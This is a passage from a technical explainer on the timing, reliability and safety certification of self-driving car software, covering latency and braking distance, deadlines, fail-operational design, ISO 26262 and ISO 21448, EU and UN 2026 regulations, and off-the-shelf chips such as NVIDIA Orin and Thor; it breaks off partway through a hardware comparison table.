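# Reliability and Real-Time Architecture of Self-Driving Software: Off-the-Shelf Computers, Real-Time Operating Systems and Safety Standards

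## What the driving computer does, and why lateness is a fault

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. Cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) send data to the driving computer, which sends commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes. The computer repeats this cycle, from fresh sensor data to fresh commands, for as long as the vehicle moves. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the January draft, an ADS must drive no worse than a careful, competent person would, as Connected Automated Driving reports in its summary, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

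A self-driving computer, like a careful driver, must brake in the right situations and soon enough. *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) describes real-time systems as ones in which the correctness of a computation depends on both its logical result and when that result appears. By that measure, a sensible braking command that arrives half a second late is a fault.

### One cycle through the software

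Wang, Maleki and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Forward*, divide the usual modular software into five stages that come after the sensors: perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The cameras produce images and the lidar produces a cloud of points. Perception turns these into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and sizes, and reads the traffic lights. Localisation works out where the car is by combining satellite positioning with an inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation), and often by matching lidar points to a stored map. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, sometimes as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning chooses a trajectory (a path with speeds attached) that keeps clear of those paths and obeys the traffic rules. Control converts the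 trajectory into a steering angle and a braking force.

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, in which localisation and perception run in parallel. Localisation has a deadline of 20 ms, and a timer triggers perception every 100 ms. Both feed planning, and control then runs every 30 ms. Planning therefore combines a very recent position with a somewhat older list of objects, and it can go wrong if the difference in age grows too large, even when every stage has worked correctly.

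Many newer systems replace some or all of these stages with one neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a trajectory or direct steering and braking commands. This approach, called end-to-end driving, removes the boundaries between stages and some of the errors that pass across them. The network must still process each new set of sensor data before the next one makes it obsolete. *Vault* (June 2026) reports that its end-to-end model takes 91.4 ms per run on a desktop graphics card. The model is required to produce ten plans a second, which leaves less than 9 ms to spare. The learned planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) took about 93 ms on an NVIDIA Orin computer in a test vehicle.

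Models that reason in words before they act are much slower. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 430 ms for one such model, 7.7 seconds for another and 10.5 seconds for the slow mode of a third, although the hardware behind some of these figures is unknown. To meet the deadline, AutoMoT and *GridDriver* (2026) both let less urgent work wait. AutoMoT updates its reasoning rarely and runs a faster action loop beside it, at 37 ms per cycle. GridDriver's network delivers the plan first, in about 33 ms, and writes the explanation a piece at a time over the following cycles.

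### What a delay costs in metres

A moving car turns delay into distance. At speed v, a delay of L seconds means that the car travels vL metres before a command takes effect. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), 100 ms is 3 m. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, add this term to the ordinary braking distance:

d = v²/(2a) + vL

where a is the strongest deceleration the car can manage. With v = 30 m/s and a = 7 m/s², roughly hard braking on a dry road, the first term is about 64 m. An extra 3 m looks small beside that. But take a car that would just have stopped at the obstacle, and start its braking 100 ms later: it arrives there still moving at √(2 × 7 × 3), or about 6.5 m/s. That is 23 km/h, enough to injure a pedestrian badly.

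The table below converts typical rates and deadlines into metres travelled at 30 m/s. The sensor rates come from a test vehicle in He and Shi (2025), *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

| Part of the cycle | Typical rate or deadline | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 42 to 120 images a second | 0.7 to 0.25 m | He and Shi |
| Lidar | 10 sweeps a second | 3 m | He and Shi |
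| Localisation | 20 ms deadline | 0.6 m | Yano and Azumi |
| Perception | every 100 ms | 3 m | Yano and Azumi |
| Planning | 10 plans a second | 3 m | *Vault* |
| Control | every 30 ms | 0.9 m | Yano and Azumi |

End-to-end latency, the delay along the whole chain from sensor to actuator, can be far longer than the delay in any single row of the table. He and Shi measured a mean of 522 ms from perception to decision on their vehicle, which ran Autoware, and about 70% of that was spent passing messages between programs. At 30 m/s, a car travels nearly 16 m in that time. Human drivers are no quicker. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives their typical reaction time as 600 to 700 ms, compared with 277 ms for a student team's racing software.

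Weng and Yun used the CARLA driving simulator to test how much delay a driving program can tolerate when a network steers and brakes directly. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car completed at least 92% of its routes in every configuration. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply. At 200 ms, the car completed between 0% and 8% of its routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. The experiment had only twelve runs per configuration, and the longer delays also came with less frequent commands, so it does not isolate the effect of delay. 150 ms is also not a universal limit, since He and Shi's vehicle drove with more than three times that delay. A network that issues the steering commands itself has no faster control stage beneath it to keep the car on the last good trajectory.

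*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found a smaller effect, also in simulation. The overall driving score rose by about 20% as the models' frame rate increased from one frame a second to twenty. The model that drove faster and more aggressively was more sensitive to delay, as the formula would predict.

### Deadlines, hard and soft

A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still acceptable, and the response time is the time from a task's release to its completion, including any wait for other tasks. In 1973, Liu and Layland's *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* distinguished hard from soft real-time systems, a distinction the field still uses. The designer of a hard system must guarantee that every response meets its deadline, while in a soft system a statistical distribution of response times is acceptable.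 Shin and Ramanathan classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline can be catastrophic. Their example is antilock braking, where the car may spin if the task does not act soon after a wheel locks. After a soft deadline, the result loses value over time. After a firm deadline, the result is useless, but the miss is not catastrophic.

A driving computer runs tasks with all of these kinds of deadline. The command to the brakes has a hard deadline, while the recording of data for later analysis has a soft one or none. Object detection is harder to classify. One late result may be merely useless, because the next camera image replaces it, but five late results in a row at 30 m/s leave the car without a current list of obstacles for 15 m.

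Regularity matters as well as speed. Jitter is the variation in a delay from one run to the next, and it is a problem for control because the calculations usually assume a fixed interval between commands. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving*, measured the interval between successive command messages on their driverless race car. The interval stayed within 0.57 ms of its intended value throughout the recorded session. At 75 m/s, a speed they designed the software for, the car travels about 4 cm in 0.57 ms.

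### Fast on average, bounded in the worst case

Two hypothetical computers must each finish every cycle within 100 ms. Computer A takes 20 ms on 999 cycles out of a thousand and 400 ms on the other, for an average of 20.4 ms. Computer B always takes between 60 and 80 ms. A is more than three times as fast on average, but at ten cycles a second it misses its deadline about once every 100 seconds, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels 12 m before the late result appears. B is better for driving because it always meets the deadline, and the car never travels more than 2.4 m before a result appears.

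Testing alone will not always expose a machine like A. If the slow cycle came up once in a million, it would occur about once in 28 hours of driving, and a ten-hour test would probably miss it. A fleet of a thousand such cars, each driven ten hours a day, would meet it about 360 times daily. According to Vardanega's lecture slides, *Real-Time Systems*, there was a 1 in 67 chance of a brief computer overload during start-up before the first space shuttle flight in April 1981, and the overload happened. The slides also cite the computer scientist Stankovic's point that real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing.

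Depending on the order in which it runs tasks, a computer can finish all its work sooner and still miss a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six tasks on two processors, where one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes everything by time 26 but misses the deadline at 16. Another takes until 31 but meets both deadlines. A brake controller could not use the first schedule, though it would suit an office computer well.

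*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a limit of 1.2 seconds for driving models in a November 2026 field test. With the vehicle parked, the best-scoring model's median time was within the limit when only the network was timed. The model exceeded the limit at the 95th percentile (the time that one plan in twenty exceeds) when the measurement also included data input and publishing the plan. The time for the network alone can therefore rule a model out, but it cannot show that the model is fast enough. Even a 95th percentile does not give an upper bound, because it doesn't show how long the slowest 5% of plans take.

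Most of this hardware was designed for good average performance. Off-the-shelf (COTS) parts are chips, boards, operating systems and libraries that a manufacturer buys from a catalogue rather than having them designed for a particular vehicle. Wang and colleagues mention an industrial PC with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card, which the Chinese company Baidu recommended for its Apollo driving software. The appeal of such parts is their computing power. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests of three end-to-end networks, ordinary processors without a graphics card could not reach ten frames a second, apart from one borderline result. Thirty years earlier, Shin and Ramanathan had already recognised the drawback that caches and branch prediction, which make catalogue processors fast on average, also make the duration of any single run hard to predict.

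A real-time operating system (RTOS) removes part of that uncertainty because it is designed to keep the delay before an urgent task runs below a known limit. It does not shorten the task itself or limit how long it takes. Yano and Azumi point out that driving software takes longer when the scene contains more objects or the lidar returns more points, and that programs running at the same time slow each other down. A time limit that covered every case would be too pessimistic to use, while a safety margin added to the longest measured time may still be too small. They conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines, and that the car needs a safe response when one occurs.

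### No driver to hand over to

In a car with driver assistance, the driver watches the road throughout and can take over if the computer fails. A lane-keeping computer that fails can therefore sound a warning and stop steering. In a driverless car nobody is there to take over, so switching off is not safe by itself. At 30 m/s, a car that goes two seconds without steering travels 60 m uncontrolled.

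A system is fail-safe if a fault puts it into a state that is safe without further action, as when a railway signal drops to red because its power fails. A fail-operational system can keep performing its function after a fault, at least in reduced form. A driverless car at speed has to be fail-operational for a while, because its safe state is standing still in a suitable place and it must drive there. This manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, is called the minimal-risk manoeuvre. Braking to a stop from 30 m/s at 7 m/s² takes more than four seconds, and the steering, brakes and at least one computer must work throughout. The system must also react within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), which is the time from the fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes.

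Sagmeister and colleagues found that a race car at high speed cannot always make an emergency stop safely, so their software chooses among several kinds of stop. For a minor fault, the car slows down with everything still running. If valid trajectories stop arriving, it follows an emergency trajectory that the planner prepared in advance. It brakes hard with the wheels straight only if control or localisation has failed, because a car stopping this way cannot follow a bend. Yano and Azumi stress that any fallback has to work while the normal functions are failing, so the Autoware configuration they describe keeps copies of the necessary programs on a second computer as well as on the main one.

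### Broken, late or wrong

A driving computer can let its passengers down in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Hardware can break when a sensor goes dead, a power supply fails, or a disturbance flips a bit in memory and changes a number. A second computer helps, provided that the same event does not disable both. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions of this kind, requires more rigour at each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D.

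Results can come late even when every component is healthy, because the scene is crowded, another program is occupying the memory, or a message is waiting in a queue. A spare computer running the same software under the same load may well be late at the same moment. It helps instead to control when each program runs and what else may run beside it.

Software can also work as designed, on sound hardware and on time, and still make a wrong decision. Wang and colleagues note that neural networks sometimes make incorrect decisions that carry through to the final outcome. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, two computers running that network on the same image will produce the same error, so comparing their outputs will not reveal it. The defences against such errors are training, testing, and sensors that do not share the same weakness.

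This scheme classifies ordinary programming errors by their effects. A program that crashes never sends its result to the rest of the car, while one that miscalculates sends a wrong number, much as a damaged chip would.

Designers sometimes have to choose between a later result and a less accurate one. Weng and Yun shrank the camera image to three quarters of its width and height, which gave the network less to compute. The car kept to its lane about as well, but it ran more red lights, because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. When they switched to the full image near traffic lights and accepted the longer delay, red-light violations in one set of runs fell from 42 to 15. The switch required knowing in advance where the lights were, and a real car would have to get those locations from a map.

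## What safety standards and regulations require of the architecture

The main safety standards and the laws on automated driving set limits on failures and require evidence of how engineers developed the system, but they let the manufacturer choose the computer, the operating system and the number of spare processors. In practice this choice is limited, because off-the-shelf parts can rarely meet the strictest limits without a second computer or a separate checking program.

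Standards are voluntary, although carmakers usually write them into their suppliers' contracts. ISO 26262 is the standard that most directly affects driving computers. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO published it in 2011 and revised it in December 2018. A third edition is in preparation, and the industry expects it in 2027 or later.

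### From a hazard to an ASIL

The analysis starts from the vehicle, not the computer. Engineers define an item, which is a system or group of systems that performs a function of the whole vehicle, such as automated driving on motorways. They list the ways it could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone, and give every combination three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
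- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common).
- Controllability runs from C1 (the driver or others involved can easily avoid the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot).

ISO 26262 converts the ratings into an ASIL with a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, which requires only ordinary quality management.

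A fault that steers a car out of its lane on a motorway has severity S3 and exposure E4. If an alert driver has both hands on the wheel and the lane-keeping motor is weak, engineers might rate controllability at C1. The three ratings then add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault is ASIL D, even with identical electronics. The ratings are judgements, and two companies can reach different ones for similar cars.

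An ASIL applies to a safety goal, such as "the vehicle must not leave its lane unintentionally", and the requirements on each part that serves the goal inherit it. An "ASIL D chip" is shorthand for a chip whose maker developed it to be usable for ASIL D requirements.

### Targets for hardware and methods for software

Hardware can fail at random, so ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for it that depend on what a fault does. A single-point fault directly violates a safety goal in a part that has no protection. A residual fault violates a safety goal because the existing protection fails to catch it. A latent fault does no harm alone, but it goes unnoticed and leaves the car exposed to the next fault. For example, if the circuit that compares two processor cores breaks, the cores still work, but an error in one of them would go undetected.

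If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and the subscripts stand for single-point, residual and latent faults, the two percentage targets are:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_SP + λ_R) / λ

Latent fault metric = 1 − λ_L / (λ − λ_SP − λ_R)

A third target limits the average probability per hour that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
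|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric, at least | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric, at least | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Hourly failure probability, below | 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

ASIL A has no such targets, and for ASIL B they are only recommendations.

Suppose the hardware of a driving computer has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, and its protections catch all but 8 FIT of the dangerous faults. Its single-point fault metric is 99.2%, which meets the ASIL D target. If 80 of the remaining 992 FIT are latent, its latent fault metric is 91.9%, which also passes. A computer three times as large with the same percentages would pass both tests too, but its uncaught faults would total 24 FIT, well over the limit on failures per hour. Large chips therefore need better protection than small ones to be equally safe.

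The 10 FIT target applies to a safety goal of the whole item, though papers often apply it to a single chip. Failures in the sensors, power supplies, computer and steering motor may all be able to violate the same goal, and their failure rates add up. The smaller computer in the example would leave 2 FIT for everything else. The 2018 edition gives some latitude where several separate systems serve one goal, but it does not allow 10 FIT for every chip. A million cars that meet the target, each driven 400 hours a year, could still have up to four hardware failures a year that violate the goal.

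A faulty program fails every time the same conditions recur rather than at random, so a failure rate means little, and ISO 26262 grades development methods instead. To measure how thoroughly tests exercise a program, it highly recommends branch coverage (the tests take every branch in the code) from ASIL B upwards. For ASIL D it also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the alternative.

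Some of the software requirements concern timing. Developers must estimate upper limits for execution time, memory and communication. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends restricting interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop one task for another. Yano and Azumi's objection applies to the upper limits, since a limit that covers every case may be too pessimistic to use.

### How long a fault may last

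The fault-tolerant time interval limits how long the system has to detect a fault and react to it. The interval starts when the fault occurs, not when the computer detects it, and both detection and reaction must finish before the hazardous event. If a check runs every 100 ms, a fault that occurs just after one check can go undetected for almost 100 ms.

The interval depends on the vehicle function and its surroundings. A frozen steering command leaves more time to respond at walking pace than on a motorway bend, so a chip maker can state how quickly its chip reports an error but not whether that is quick enough.

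If the system cannot reach a safe state within the interval, ISO 26262 allows an emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the vehicle safe until it reaches that state. In a driverless car, this is the minimal-risk manoeuvre. It also has a time limit, because the car may be running on its last working computer and a second fault could leave it with none.

### Splitting a requirement and keeping programs apart

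Developing a whole driving program to ASIL D would be very expensive, and the standard's methods are poorly suited to large neural networks. Designers can instead use ASIL decomposition to divide one requirement between two redundant elements, one or both of which can have a lower rating. An ASIL D requirement can become B + B, C + A or D + QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means an element developed to ASIL B as half of an ASIL D pair.

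Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent, meaning that a failure in one must not spread to the other and no single event may disable both. Two copies of one program on two chips are not independent, since the same programming error would affect both. Decomposition also does not change the hardware targets, so a B + B pair still has to meet the ASIL D figures in the table.

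In a D + QM split, an uncertified neural network can propose a trajectory, and a small ASIL D program rejects it if it is dangerous. This suits a requirement such as "do not steer harder than the tyres can hold", which the small program can check from the speed and the steering angle. The split is much less suitable for "do not hit pedestrians", because to satisfy that requirement by itself, the checking program would have to find the pedestrians, which is the hard task the designer brought in the network to do.

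Programs with different ratings often share a computer without being redundant. The designer can then develop all of them to the highest ASIL present or demonstrate freedom from interference, which means that no failure spreads from a less critical program to a more critical one. ISO 26262 groups the possible failures under three headings:

- Timing and execution: one program holds the processor too long, or two programs wait for each other for ever.
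- Memory: one program overwrites another's data or fills the space it needs.
- Exchange of information: messages get lost, delayed, repeated, corrupted or sent to the wrong place.

Freedom from interference is a weaker requirement than independence, because it does not cover a single event, such as a power failure, that stops both programs together. Of the three kinds of interference, timing interference is usually the hardest to rule out on an off-the-shelf chip. Hardware can block a forbidden write to memory, but two programs that never touch each other's data may still slow each other down.

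### How bought parts get in

A company that sells operating systems or chips can develop its product to ISO 26262 without knowing which car will use it, by treating the product as a safety element out of context (SEooC). The supplier assumes plausible requirements, develops the product to meet them, and lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. An operating-system supplier might assume, for example, that the chip reports memory errors and that an external timer restarts the computer if the software hangs. The carmaker's engineers must check every assumption against the real vehicle. If one does not hold, they must add the missing protection or change the design, and the supplier's certificate does not support that part of their safety argument.

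Much of the software that carmakers want to buy was never developed to ISO 26262. If they use existing software unmodified, they can follow the standard's process for the qualification of software components. Engineers specify what the component must do, test it in normal and faulty conditions, and record its known errors. This process suits a small mathematical library with a stable specification far better than an operating system with millions of lines of code.

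ISO 26262 sorts hardware elements into three classes by complexity. A resistor is in class I, and its ordinary quality record is nearly enough. A simple sensor may be in class II, which requires analysis and tests. Processors are in class III because nobody can judge them without knowing their internal design. They should preferably be developed to the standard from the start, and a carmaker that uses one that wasn't must argue separately that the risk of design errors is low.

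An argument from service history, called proven in use, requires about 1.2 billion hours of driving without a relevant incident for ASIL D. A hundred thousand cars driven 400 hours a year would need 30 years to accumulate that. The history must also come from the same version in comparable use, but driving software changes every few weeks or months.

ISO/PAS 8926, published in 2024, gives engineers a method for deciding what extra analysis and testing existing software needs if its developers wrote it without ISO 26262 in mind. Open-source code is an obvious candidate for this method, and suppliers of certified Linux have an interest in the specification.

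### What ISO 26262 leaves out

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so it provides little help when a network that is working as designed mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for conditions that expose the limits of the sensors or algorithms, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and then improve the design or restrict where the system may drive.

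Late results can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If the engineers specified a 100 ms deadline and the software misses it because the scene is crowded, the software has violated its requirement and ISO 26262 applies. If they specified no deadline, or one too long for the traffic, the software met its requirements but the requirements were insufficient, so ISO 21448 applies. If different departments do the two analyses, both can miss the problem.

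ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to machine learning, including choosing training data and monitoring a neural network after release. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers security, since an attacker can send a false braking command that no hardware check will detect as a fault.

Two further documents deal with the automated vehicle as a whole. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates the first, ISO/TS 5083, to 2025. It covers level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operating conditions. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after release, but exempts systems already in operation or development when it appeared. Before that, companies relied on documents such as a BMW Group white paper, which was intended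 as guidance and not as a standard. The second document, UL 4600, is an American standard first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the topics the argument must cover but does not prescribe the technology.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking.

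Its clauses on failures require the system to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If it cannot, it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest possible place and aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. From 30 m/s, a stop at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 m, so the parts of the system that still work must keep working for at least that long, or longer if the nearest safe place is further on. The vehicle may not set off again until self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the failure is gone.

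The regulation does not require a second computer. Its examples of possible designs include a partial fallback system, a separate redundant system, diverse systems for the same function, and removal of the function. A manufacturer that chooses a backup must explain how the changeover works, what checks it contains and what its limits are. The documents must also state the priority of signals that share a data line wherever priority could affect performance or safety, so the manufacturer must submit part of the real-time design to the authority.

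The tests narrow the choice of architecture. The authority checks how the system reacts to a fault in "any individual unit" by feeding in the signals that a failed unit would produce. If that unit is the only driving computer, the vehicle has to come to a safe stop without it. At motorway speed, this probably requires a second channel that can at least steer and brake.

The regulation also contains a figure for delay. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

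v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the strongest deceleration, ρ the time the system needs to start braking and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a speed difference of 60 km/h the limit comes to 1.64 seconds. Suppose instead that the system needed 522 ms to start braking, the mean delay from perception to decision in He and Shi's test vehicle. It would hit the other car with about 33 km/h of speed difference left. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in, so software that predicted the move could recover some of the lost time.

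A footnote gives an indicative limit for overall safety of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This limit counts deaths from every cause, including wrong decisions made while the hardware is working properly, so it is not comparable with the 10 FIT of ISO 26262. Road tests alone could hardly confirm that a car meets the limit before it goes on sale. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to do this.

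The authority therefore relies heavily on documents and audits. It spot-checks the manufacturer's safety argument and audits its safety management system, the processes the company uses to find, track and correct hazards. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

Until this year, the EU scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for that limit to be lifted for automated valet parking, where the speed may not exceed 30 km/h. It did not change the clauses on failures, but extended the manufacturer's duties over suppliers to cover any organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system.

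### The UN texts of June 2026

The UN forum that voted on automated driving in June 2026 produced two texts because it sets requirements for new vehicles under two separate treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, but it does not become law automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

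Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of early December 2026. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June, and the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, will not be bound at that date.

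Both texts centre on the safety case, which the manufacturer has to support with simulation, track tests and road tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

That evidence must also cover failures. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a clause of Regulation No. 185 under which test scenarios must cover "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations", and another that requires scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback. Foretellix also argues that distance driven no longer counts as evidence, but it sells software for measuring scenario coverage, so that view deserves some caution.

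The UN drafters treated architecture much as the EU did. A 10 June proposal for the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions". The EU regulation gives the same four examples. Last-minute amendments also changed the fallback requirements of Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

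The UN texts call the state after a fallback a mitigated risk condition. According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the texts specify when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or the exact end state. The vehicle should finish stationary with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what still works. A damaged system needs a few seconds of steering and braking to stop in its lane, but may need minutes of nearly complete driving to leave the motorway.

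Manufacturers will also have to report certain failures in service. An August 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes loss of redundancy and degraded computing capability among these failures. Under the proposal, manufacturers would have to report the failure of a backup computer while the main one kept driving, even if no passenger noticed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

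### Prescribed architecture or argued safety case

Vehicle law prescribes architecture in some places. For example, the UN braking rules require a car to keep enough braking on its unaffected wheels when one part of its hydraulics leaks. A similar rule for driving computers might require two computers of different designs, on separate power supplies, each able to stop the car.

An inspector could check such a rule by looking at the vehicle and unplugging one computer. Every manufacturer would face the same requirement, and none could avoid it by offering an optimistic estimate of failure rates. China is moving partly in this direction. Its industry ministry plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the GTR, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), although more detailed requirements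 would not necessarily prescribe a fixed computer design.

One architecture does not fit every vehicle. A car parking itself at 30 km/h can stop within about two seconds and 9 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², so a simple circuit that applies the brakes may be all the backup it needs. A lorry on a motorway needs a backup that can perceive its surroundings and steer. A fixed rule would be too strict for the car or too weak for the lorry, and it would also become outdated. For instance, a requirement for separate perception and planning computers would make little sense for an end-to-end network. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), supported the draft GTR because it favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

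A safety case can be written for any design, but the company that writes it also wants to sell the vehicle. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because those responsible had treated the work as paperwork for an aircraft they already believed to be safe. An authority that only spot-checks the safety case for a driving computer could miss a similar gap, and two authorities without agreed guidance could judge the same safety case differently.

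Fixed tests also have to be carried out honestly. After irregularities in vehicle certification were found in Japan in 2024, the transport ministry added sampling tests of production vehicles from April 2026 (*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). The United States relies more on checks after sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator looks for defects in the reports it receives.

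The EU's mixture seems better than either pure approach. The manufacturer may choose any architecture, but the authority can simulate the failure of any unit and watch what the vehicle does, so the result does not depend on how well the manufacturer argues. However, failing one unit at a time will not reveal a programming error shared by the main computer and its backup, so the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's analysis for such errors.

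## Off-the-shelf computing hardware and its built-in protections

A university group can build a driving computer from an industrial PC and a gaming graphics card. A carmaker more often starts from an automotive system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processor cores, a graphics processor, AI accelerators and shared memory controllers on one chip. Both are off-the-shelf because anyone can order them from a catalogue, but only the automotive SoC comes with the failure analysis that ISO 26262 requires. Tesla, NIO and XPeng design chips for their own cars. Tesla's chips are partly off-the-shelf because they contain standard Arm processor cores, but no other carmaker can order the finished chip.

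### What each kind gives up

The PC offers the most computing power for the money but the least evidence about how it fails. Makers usually specify consumer chips for 0 to 70 °C, whereas AEC-Q100, the usual qualification standard for car chips, requires a range of −40 °C to at least 85 °C. Consumer graphics cards have no safety manual or published failure rate, and many lack error-correcting memory. Their makers may replace a model after two years, while a carmaker may build one car model for seven and have to supply spare parts for another ten. Chip makers also keep important details secret. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues noted in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (2019) that NVIDIA does not publish how its graphics processors divide work among their units.

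Researchers still buy these PCs because they can write software on a desktop, run it in the car, and upgrade by putting a faster card in the same slot. They also have a test driver behind the wheel in case the computer fails.

An automotive SoC gives up some speed and a good deal of openness. Its supplier provides a safety manual and usually promises at least ten years of supply, but often shows the detailed documents only to selected customers. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Programming on Safety Island*, johannes.gehring asked how to run code on Orin's supervising cores and reported being unable to open the guide that explains it. Buyers also have to check which version of a chip they are getting. According to a reply in *Function Safety*, another thread on the forum, the commercial Jetson Orin modules, popular in robotics, do not have the functional safety elements enabled.

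Carmakers accept these limits because developing a chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and because ISO 26262 lets them build on the supplier's analysis. Texas Instruments, which helped draft the standard's guidance on safety elements out of context, says this guidance made it legitimate to use catalogue parts in safety-critical systems. The company designed its Hercules microcontrollers without knowing which car would use them. It assumed that a timer fault could become dangerous in about 100 ms in stability control and 10 ms in power steering, and designed for the shorter time.

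A carmaker with its own chip controls the documentation, the supply and the choice of protections. But it has to find every design error itself, because no other customers use the chip and report problems, and outsiders can check very little.

### Inside Orin and Thor

NVIDIA's Orin and its successor, Thor, are off-the-shelf systems-on-chip (SoCs) for automated driving. The Orin figures below come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025), and the Thor figures come from NVIDIA (2025). TOPS means trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

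| Part | Orin | Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Application cores | 12 Arm Cortex-A78A | Arm Neoverse V3AE |
| Graphics processor | up to 167 TOPS | up to 1,000 TOPS |
| Other accelerators | two for neural networks (87 TOPS), one for image processing, one for optical flow | one for image processing, one for optical flow |
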